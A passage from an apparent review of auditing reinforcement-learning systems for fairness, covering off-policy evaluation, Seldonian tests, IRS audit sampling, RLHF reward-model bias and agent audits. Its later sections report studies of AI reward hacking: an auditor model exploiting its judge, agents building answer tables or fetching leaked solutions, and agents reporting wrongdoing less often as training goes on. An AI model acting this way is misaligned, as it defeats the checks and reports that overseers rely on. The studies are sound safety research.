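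The developers of the AI Clinician, a 2018 sepsis policy, acknowledged in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that "little inference can be drawn" where two policies differ. Lee et al. (2026) still faced this difficulty in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, where they found an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 patients for a sepsis policy built on a language model.

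An alternative is fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the return of a fixed policy. It can combine steps from different people's records, so it doesn't need anyone whose whole record matches the policy's choices. However, its accuracy depends on how well the model predicts what follows actions that are rare in the data.

The estimate can also be wrong because of the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for preventing blood clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Importance sampling was unusable, with an effective sample size of 0.21%, even though each patient's record contained only two decisions. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated that a learned policy was slightly better than the doctors, by 0.0069 units of reward. Adding a penalty for early deterioration to the reward increased the apparent gain to 0.0101, which was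 statistically significant (p = 0.0002).

But the reward was based mainly on disability after three months, which depends heavily on how ill a patient was on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the part of the outcomes that a model could predict using patients' initial condition, the estimated gain fell to 0.0025, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A standard check for hidden causes had not revealed the problem because it doesn't examine the reward. Rhee also found that reading the expected return from the learner's own Q-values gave gains 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. An auditor should therefore not accept a company's Q-values as evidence of how well its policy works.

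### Statistical tests before release

An auditor can also examine the procedure that produces policies. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that must satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a(D) is the policy that algorithm a produces from D, and g measures some unwanted behaviour, where positive values are unacceptable. The user chooses g and the permitted probability of failure, δ. For example, g could be the difference between two groups' returns minus a tolerance.

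The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to choose a promising candidate, and the second to test whether the data give enough confidence that g is at most zero. If the candidate passes, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the user keeps the existing policy.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, for whom a policy calculated the insulin dose before each meal. The unwanted behaviour was an increase in dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often returned policies that caused such an increase, although its reward penalised low blood sugar. The new algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original policy with one to five months of data.

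They also predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The new algorithm kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. The project's website, Seldonian ML, mentions sepsis treatment as another application.

The guarantee applies to the algorithm across all datasets, so the chance that a particular returned policy is unacceptable can be higher than δ. Suppose δ is 5% and the algorithm finds no solution for 90 out of 100 datasets. Five of the ten policies it does return could be unacceptable without violating the guarantee.

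Repeated updates weaken the protection further. If every monthly candidate is unacceptable and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 46%. An auditor could require a limit of 0.4% per update, which keeps the yearly risk below 5% but makes "no solution found" more common.

For long sequences of decisions, the test may hardly ever pass anything. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the statistical tools that Thomas and colleagues use, gives a margin of error of

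(range of possible values) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

In the lending example, returns between 0 and 1 become weighted returns between 0 and 1,024. With 100,000 records and δ = 5%, the margin is about 4, which is four times the range of the unweighted returns. Other bounds can be tighter, but a lender with these records is unlikely to be able to prove much about a very different policy. Thomas and colleagues also point out that their framework can't prevent behaviour that the user never thought of.

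### Simulation and the search for failures

An auditor with a simulator can avoid the shortage of matching records by running the policy as often as necessary. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, used lending simulations to follow a policy's effects over many rounds. An auditor can also repeat a run and change only the applicant's group.

An audit run in a simulator is only as reliable as the simulator. Henderson and colleagues doubt that simulations of public policy are accurate enough for training real policies, and the same doubt applies to auditing them. One check is to run the old policy in the simulator and reject the simulator if the results don't match real records. A simulator that passes can still be wrong about actions the old policy never took.

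Even in a good simulator, ordinary runs may miss rare failures. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, presented a method in September that searches for them. It tests teams of agents trained together, and measures fairness by Jain's index:

J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)² / (N × (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²))

where xᵢ is agent i's total reward in a run and N is the number of agents. The index is 1 when all the rewards are equal. If two of three agents share the reward equally and the third gets nothing, it is 4/6, or about 0.67.

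FairTest keeps a collection of recorded runs and looks for new ones that are less fair. It changes agents' positions partway through a run and lets the policy continue from there. It also joins parts of different runs at similar points, and later executes the combined runs to check that the failures are real. It chooses which runs to pursue using a model that predicts unfairness and a measure of how uncertain the agents' choices are. The uncertainty measure is useful because a small change can easily reverse an uncertain choice.

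Wang and Xie tested it on three simulated tasks with three agents each. The table shows the average number of unfair runs for one of the two training algorithms they used:

| Task | Index that counts as unfair | Random testing | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | 0.80 or less | 84 | 1,127 |
| Collecting food | 0.67 or less | 4,702 | 20,592 |
| Chasing prey | 0.80 or less | 883 | 4,523 |

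FairTest also found more failures than three other search methods on every task. On the prey task, most of the improvement came from choosing which runs to pursue, since without this step the search found only 1,046 failures.

Some of FairTest's lead in these comparisons may reflect extra testing. Each method supposedly had a budget of 18,000 runs, but FairTest reported 20,592 failures on the food task, so either the budget leaves out some of its runs or the total counts some failures more than once. FairTest also begins each of its three rounds by running 7,500 candidates, which makes at least 22,500 runs in all.

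A search like this finds examples of failure, but it can't estimate how common failures are because it deliberately looks for bad runs. Random testing found unfair results in about 0.5% of runs on the landmark task, which is a better estimate of the policy's ordinary behaviour. An auditor needs both the rate and the examples, because the examples can help a developer find the cause.

Wang and Xie measured fairness among agents, not groups of people. They chose the thresholds partly from how the tested policies usually behaved, but an audit needs a standard that doesn't depend on the policy. Jain's index would also not detect levelling down, because it stays the same when everyone's reward falls by half. An auditor could adapt the method to lending by searching for the sequences of applications that produce the largest gap between two groups, limiting the search to sequences that real applicants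 could plausibly produce.

### Artificial user accounts

Outsiders can test a live recommender system without the company's help by creating artificial accounts, which researchers often call sock puppets. For example, to find out whether a job site shows fewer well-paid jobs to women, an auditor could create 300 accounts with a man's profile and 300 with a woman's, have them all follow the same script of searches and clicks, and compare the adverts they receive.

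The auditor should treat each account, rather than each advert, as one observation, because a recommender's later choices for an account depend on its earlier clicks. With 300 accounts in each group and one advert from each account, the auditor would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 30% of the adverts shown to one group and 20% of those shown to the other were for well-paid jobs. Creating the accounts in random order and running them at the same time keeps the auditor from mistaking a change in the available jobs for discrimination.

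Identical scripts test whether the system treats people differently when they behave the same way, but they don't capture the feedback between the system and its real users. For example, if women click less often on well-paid jobs because the site has rarely shown them any, the recommender may learn to show them even fewer. The auditor can use different scripts for men and women, based on how real users behave, but the result then depends on how realistic the scripts are.

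The company may also detect the accounts and treat them differently. If it doesn't detect them, their clicks may enter the training data and slightly change the system for everyone else. Artificial accounts can't get jobs, so this method can measure what people see but not what happens to them afterwards.

### Tax audits and reserved random samples

A deployed system also produces its own records, but its decisions determine which cases they include. The US Internal Revenue Service faces this problem when it chooses tax returns to examine. Choosing suspicious returns helps it recover unpaid tax, but it also has to estimate how much tax goes unpaid across the whole population.

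Suppose there are 1,000 returns. In 100 high-risk returns, people have underpaid by an average of $10,000, and in the other 900 by an average of $500. The true average is $1,450. If the agency examines half of the high-risk returns and 5% of the others, it examines 50 and 45, and the average underpayment in its records is $5,500. The weighting described earlier for experimental loans corrects this, with each high-risk return counting twice and each of the others 20 times:

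(50 × 2 × $10,000 + 45 × 20 × $500) / 1,000 = $1,450

The correction works only if the agency knows the probabilities and none of them is zero.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of choosing tax returns to audit, using data from 2006 to 2014. The IRS had already examined all these returns as part of a random sample, so the researchers could check each estimate against the right answer. Each method chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

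| How the method chose returns | Tax recovered | Average bias of the estimate | Spread between repetitions | Examinations finding almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic about uncertain returns | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
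| The same, but estimating from the random 10% only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Known probabilities that rise with risk | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The two methods with no reserved random sample recovered about as much tax as any other, but their estimates were off by 15–16%. Choosing 60 of the 600 returns at random cut the bias to 6.1%. The differences in revenue among the last five rows could be due to chance.

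Henderson and colleagues prefer the method in the last row. It sorts tax returns into bins by predicted risk, chooses a bin with a higher probability for riskier ones, and then picks a return at random within that bin. Because these probabilities are known, the returns can be weighted to give an estimate that is correct on average. Any one estimate can still be far off, since the spread is 31%. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 10% for the fourth method and 31% for the last, so the fourth method would usually come closer despite its bias. The argument for the last method is that an agency can calculate how uncertain an unbiased estimate is, but can't tell how large a bias is without knowing the right answer. US rules also require statistically valid estimates.

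The study also shows how a learner's uncertainty can affect groups differently. The optimistic method examined more people with high incomes than the second method did, apparently because the model's predictions for them were less certain, but it did not recover more tax. More than half of the random examinations found almost nothing, and so burdened people who had done little or nothing wrong.

The IRS has since changed its actual sampling. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two samples that the agency now draws with the help of AI models. One has 1,500 returns and gives every return some chance of selection, while the other has 2,500 and focuses on taxpayers likely to owe a lot. The agency has therefore kept a random sample, but its small size makes estimates for small groups less precise. Earlier samples included more than 2,500 returns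 claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-income workers, and the new design includes fewer than 500. With a fifth of the data, the margin of error for this group more than doubles.

GAO also found that no set of documents contained everything an analyst would need to run or update the models. The IRS had not documented how and when it planned to update them, and had no plan for evaluating the new process, although it had already stopped using the old one. The agency's active AI applications grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 by March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*. In September, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the agency had not yet assessed the risks in some cases.

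### What an auditor must be given

Most of these methods fail without records that a company has to start keeping before the audit. The legal duties described earlier cover only some of them. An auditor needs:

- Action probabilities: the company should record the probability of every available action at the time of each decision. An auditor can estimate missing probabilities from the data, but errors carry through to the results. If a lender approved some applicants with a probability of 5% and the auditor estimates 10%, each of those borrowers counts for 10 applicants instead of 20.
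- Reward versions: the auditor needs every reward the company has used, with its discount factor and the dates it applied. Rhee's result disappeared under a different reward, and an auditor who had only one version could not have discovered this.
- Update dates: each decision should carry the version of the policy that made it. Otherwise, a year's log may mix twelve policies with different probabilities, and an average over all of them may describe none.
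- Group-level logs: these should link each person's decisions over time and include refusals, people who stopped applying, and cases still waiting for a result. Henderson and colleagues note that inspections of small facilities tend to finish sooner than those of large ones, so a log of completed cases alone would over-represent the small ones.
- A way to test: the auditor needs a frozen copy of the policy to query, permission to use artificial accounts, and a share of live decisions that the company makes at random with known probabilities.

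The smallest group the auditor has to report on should determine the size of that random share. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, a lender would have to approve about 7,700 randomly chosen applicants, about 384 of whom would belong to the group, to estimate the group's repayment rate to within five percentage points.

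## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Chatbots and coding assistants are the most widely used products of reinforcement learning. Each runs on a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make it a better assistant, often with a reward based on people's judgments of its answers.

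### Training from human feedback

This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out as follows:

1. The pretrained model learns from examples of good answers. This is supervised learning, and it produces the original model for the later steps.
2. The original model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person (a rater) picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r.
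3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model's scores have to fit the raters' choices through this formula:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The third step then looks for the policy π that maximises

expected score − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model, KL measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards strange text that the reward model overrates.

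In MDP terms, the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes when the answer is complete. If the whole answer counts as one action, training is a bandit problem, because one answer doesn't change the next prompt. Exploration means sampling varied answers. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the average score from each score and divides the difference by the standard deviation. If four answers score 2, 2, 4 and 4, the results are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and training makes the last two answers more likely.

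A developer can sample many answers to the same prompt and score them all, whereas a lender can't both approve and refuse the same applicant. Missing outcomes are therefore less of a problem for language models than for lending, although the scores are only estimates. Exploration also happens mostly before release, so it burdens the raters, who have to read the bad answers, more than users. Users bear more of that burden if the system learns from live use, as Meta intended BlenderBot 3 to do.

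The reward model is itself a supervised model, with the rater's choice as the label. An auditor can compare its accuracy across groups, much as with a credit model. But the labels are raters' opinions, and the public knows little about who the raters are.

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The reward model fits these choices exactly if A's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The policy that maximises the penalised score is

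π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β)

If both answers are equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of A become e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A 98% of the time.

The third step disadvantages the minority, even though the reward model is accurate here, because maximising a score turns a small lead into near-certainty. With β = 0.5 the model would give A 69% of the time. With β = 1 it would give A 60% of the time, as would a supervised model that learned to copy the raters' preferred answers.

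The harm depends on whether the 40% are the same people on every question. If they are, those people almost never get the answer they prefer, whereas if the minority changes from question to question, everyone gets their preferred answer fairly often. A test of equal treatment would not detect this harm, because the model gives everyone the same answers.

### MaxMin-RLHF and its successors

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model must misrepresent groups with distinctive preferences. In their model, the distance between the fitted reward and a group's own reward is at least

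ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how far its preferences differ from the others', and D limits the size of the features that the reward model uses. With two groups that make up 90% and 10% of raters, this minimum is nine times as large for the minority.

MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, without needing to know who belongs to which group. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats. The reinforcement learning step then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to increase that reward. This maximises the minimum, one of the welfare functions described earlier. In the 60/40 example, if each group values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, the resulting policy gives each answer half the time.

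The main experiment used a language model with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 play the raters. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. At a ratio of ten to one, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than tossing a coin. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's, averaged over three pairs of groups:

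| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The first row is probably a fairer comparison for MaxMin-RLHF than the middle row, because the paper describes an even split of raters for its separate reward models. For the second group, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage is only about four points over the first row, but much larger over the middle row. Each test used just 50 prompts, so a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

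Later work raised two technical objections to MaxMin-RLHF. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that it serves a minority worse as the minority's share of the raters shrinks, because the minority's reward model has less data to learn from. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns traits that the groups share, so that data from one group can help with another. *APPA* (2026) objects that MaxMin-RLHF updates the policy only for the worst-off group at each step. APPA instead gives every group a weight and adjusts the weights during training.

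A more basic objection is that the minimum ignores group size. In the 60/40 example, each answer would still get half the responses if only 1% of people preferred B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for proportional influence instead, without needing to know which group each rater belongs to. A fully proportional policy would give A 60% of the time. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) applies a similar idea within a group, so that repeated answers reflect the spread of views in that group. Proportionality makes sense for matters of taste, but if 40% of raters prefer a false medical answer, the model should not give it 40% of the time.

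### Bias in reward models

Most measurements of dialect bias compare standard American English with African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and then on machine-translated versions in African American English. The models picked the better answer less often in the translated versions, by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. When one prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher in the translated version.

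All 17 models also gave higher scores to the standard English texts themselves, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. But on texts that people had written, the effect sizes ranged from 0.34 in favour of standard English to 0.65 in favour of African American English, and 11 of the 17 models gave higher average scores to African American English. Awkward translations may therefore partly explain the large gap in the first test. A weakness of the second test is that Mire and colleagues had to score the texts without a prompt.

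Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same problems in standard English and African American English, with the same correct answers. Eight models' scores differed significantly between the dialects, but the direction depended on the task, so a developer couldn't correct the difference by adding a fixed bonus for one dialect. On average, scores were higher in standard English for algorithm problems and in African American English for logic and planning. No effect size was above 0.25.

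*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found statistically significant unfairness between social groups in every reward model it tested, although the more accurate models tended to be fairer. An earlier paper, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded stereotypes. Prompting the models to take a group's perspective didn't solve the problem.

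Recruiting more representative raters may not be enough either. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the reward model keeps some of the pretrained model's values. Reward models built from different pretrained models still differed in their values when the researchers controlled for the preference data.

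### What reinforcement learning does to the bias

A biased reward model doesn't always produce a biased policy. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen et al., 2026) found that a widely used reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. If every answer to a prompt received the same bonus, GRPO would cancel it by subtracting the average reward for that prompt. The bias affects training only if it changes the relative scores of answers to the same prompt, for example by favouring a warm tone for women and a direct list for men.

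In experiments by Demir and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning raised the overall quality of answers but increased differences in quality between groups. Their remedy uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. To compare answers fairly when a pair differs in gender, it rewrites the answers to the man's prompt so that they refer to a woman, scores them alongside the answers to the woman's prompt, and does the same in reverse. It then adjusts the rewards to shrink any remaining gap. This could narrow the gap by making answers worse for the better-served group, since it also discourages that group's high-scoring answers. Demir and colleagues report that overall quality held up, probably because the ordinary reward for quality stays in the objective.

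Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared models before and after developers trained them further to reason step by step. A language model judged whether the answers endorsed stereotypes. Stereotyping increased most in models trained by reinforcement learning, and the increase was largest when a prompt encouraged bias without naming a group. Under those prompts, the rate was 1.8% before the extra training, 6.9% after supervised training on written-out reasoning, and higher still after reinforcement learning. These are averages over the models that used each method, so differences between the models could explain some of the gap.

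Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found almost no change in bias during reinforcement learning. They tested more than 780 saved versions of language models from different points in training, measuring how often each preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. For a model with a billion parameters, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed roughly level through the later stages, including reinforcement learning, with small shifts for some kinds of bias. This is compatible with Kini and colleagues' result, because a model can express the same underlying associations more often.

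Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each group's share of the answers in the training data from 0% to 100%. On the questions covered by the training, every training sequence led the model to give the larger group's answer more often than it appeared in the data. This amplification was smallest for sequences that ended with GRPO. It was larger for supervised training alone and for sequences that ended with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. One possible reason is that GRPO learns from differences between sampled answers, so it has little to learn from once the samples nearly all agree. The 98% in the earlier example holds only if training continues until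 it reaches the best policy, which may not happen in practice.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce bias if the reward targets it. *BiasGRPO* (2026) trained a model with a reward for less biased text, and the model's results on bias tests improved as it sampled more answers per prompt.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) helps to explain these differences. It shows that training initially makes agreement with the user more common if the original model's agreeing answers receive higher rewards on average than its other answers. The same reasoning applies to stereotyped answers, which initially become more common if their average reward is higher than that of other answers and rarer if it is lower. A developer can check this before training by sampling answers from the original model and comparing their rewards.

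### Testing whether agents follow the rules

Language models increasingly work as agents that book flights, change records and run programs. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated audit of whether such an agent follows its operator's rules. The agent was a simulated flight-booking assistant with 20 rules, such as asking for confirmation before changing a booking. The auditor, a smaller language model playing a customer, was trained with reinforcement learning and related methods to expose breaches. It received full credit for the first breach of a rule in a conversation, half for the second and none after that.

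| Auditor | Rules it caught the agent breaking |
|---|---|
| Fixed script | 1 of 20 |
| Untrained model | 7 of 20 |
| Untrained model with a few examples | 9 of 20 |
| Trained model | 11 of 20 |
| Simulated customer who cooperates with the agent | 12 of 20 |

Training helped a small auditor model outperform the larger untrained ones, but a simulated customer who completed bookings caught one more breach than it did. In the trained auditor's tests, over 90% of the agent's actions were searches, so many rules about bookings were never tested and shouldn't be counted as obeyed.

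The audit also showed why the auditor's own reward needs checking. Mishra and colleagues first used a language model to judge four of the rules, but it agreed with human reviewers only 39.6% of the time. During training, one auditor learned to exploit the judge's errors. The judge's reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302, but a stricter check upheld none of them. The table uses the stricter check.

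### Inspecting the training itself

Developers can also find problems in the records of training. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents on tasks in 147 simulated environments and inspected between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They looked for suspicious patterns, such as many sessions with exactly the same score, and rebuilt the best-scoring work to see what it did. They made 305 fixes and found that 60 environments had leaked some form of the answer to the agents.

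Scores alone would have hidden much of this behavior. Agents that had to write a compiler (a program that translates code) found an existing one in their workspace, and one agent used it to build a table of correct outputs. The table scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Closing one loophole sometimes led agents to another. After the team removed solutions from the stored history of some programming tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched material from the internet instead. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

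In the same study, agents that came across wrongdoing almost always refused to take part, but in two of three scenarios they reported it to humans less often as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they didn't test that explanation.

Outsiders seldom see such records. They can sometimes work out which prompts the developer used if they have the model's weights from before and after reinforcement learning. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that compares how often the two versions solve a problem and how much their answers differ. Given one prompt from the training set and one from outside it, the method picks out the training prompt about 80% of the time. It works poorly on prompts that the model could already answer well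 before this training, and outsiders can't use it when a company keeps its weights private.

An auditor without access to a model's weights or training records can still give it identical tasks on behalf of people from different groups, then grade and compare the results. Such comparisons may become more important, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

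### No longer a small body of results

Research on fairness in RLHF has grown beyond a small body of results since Reuel and Ma listed it as a gap in 2024. At least five papers have measured group or dialect bias in reward models, and others have proposed methods for combining conflicting preferences. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares several of these methods, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) develops theory on guarantees for groups.

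Few studies compare the same language model before and after reinforcement learning to see how it affects differences between groups, and most of those use small open models rather than the products people use most. Kini and colleagues checked the published reports for eight models or model families and found tests of stereotyping in only three. Hardly anyone has measured whether one group of users gets worse help from a chatbot over months of use, or what happens to those users as a result.
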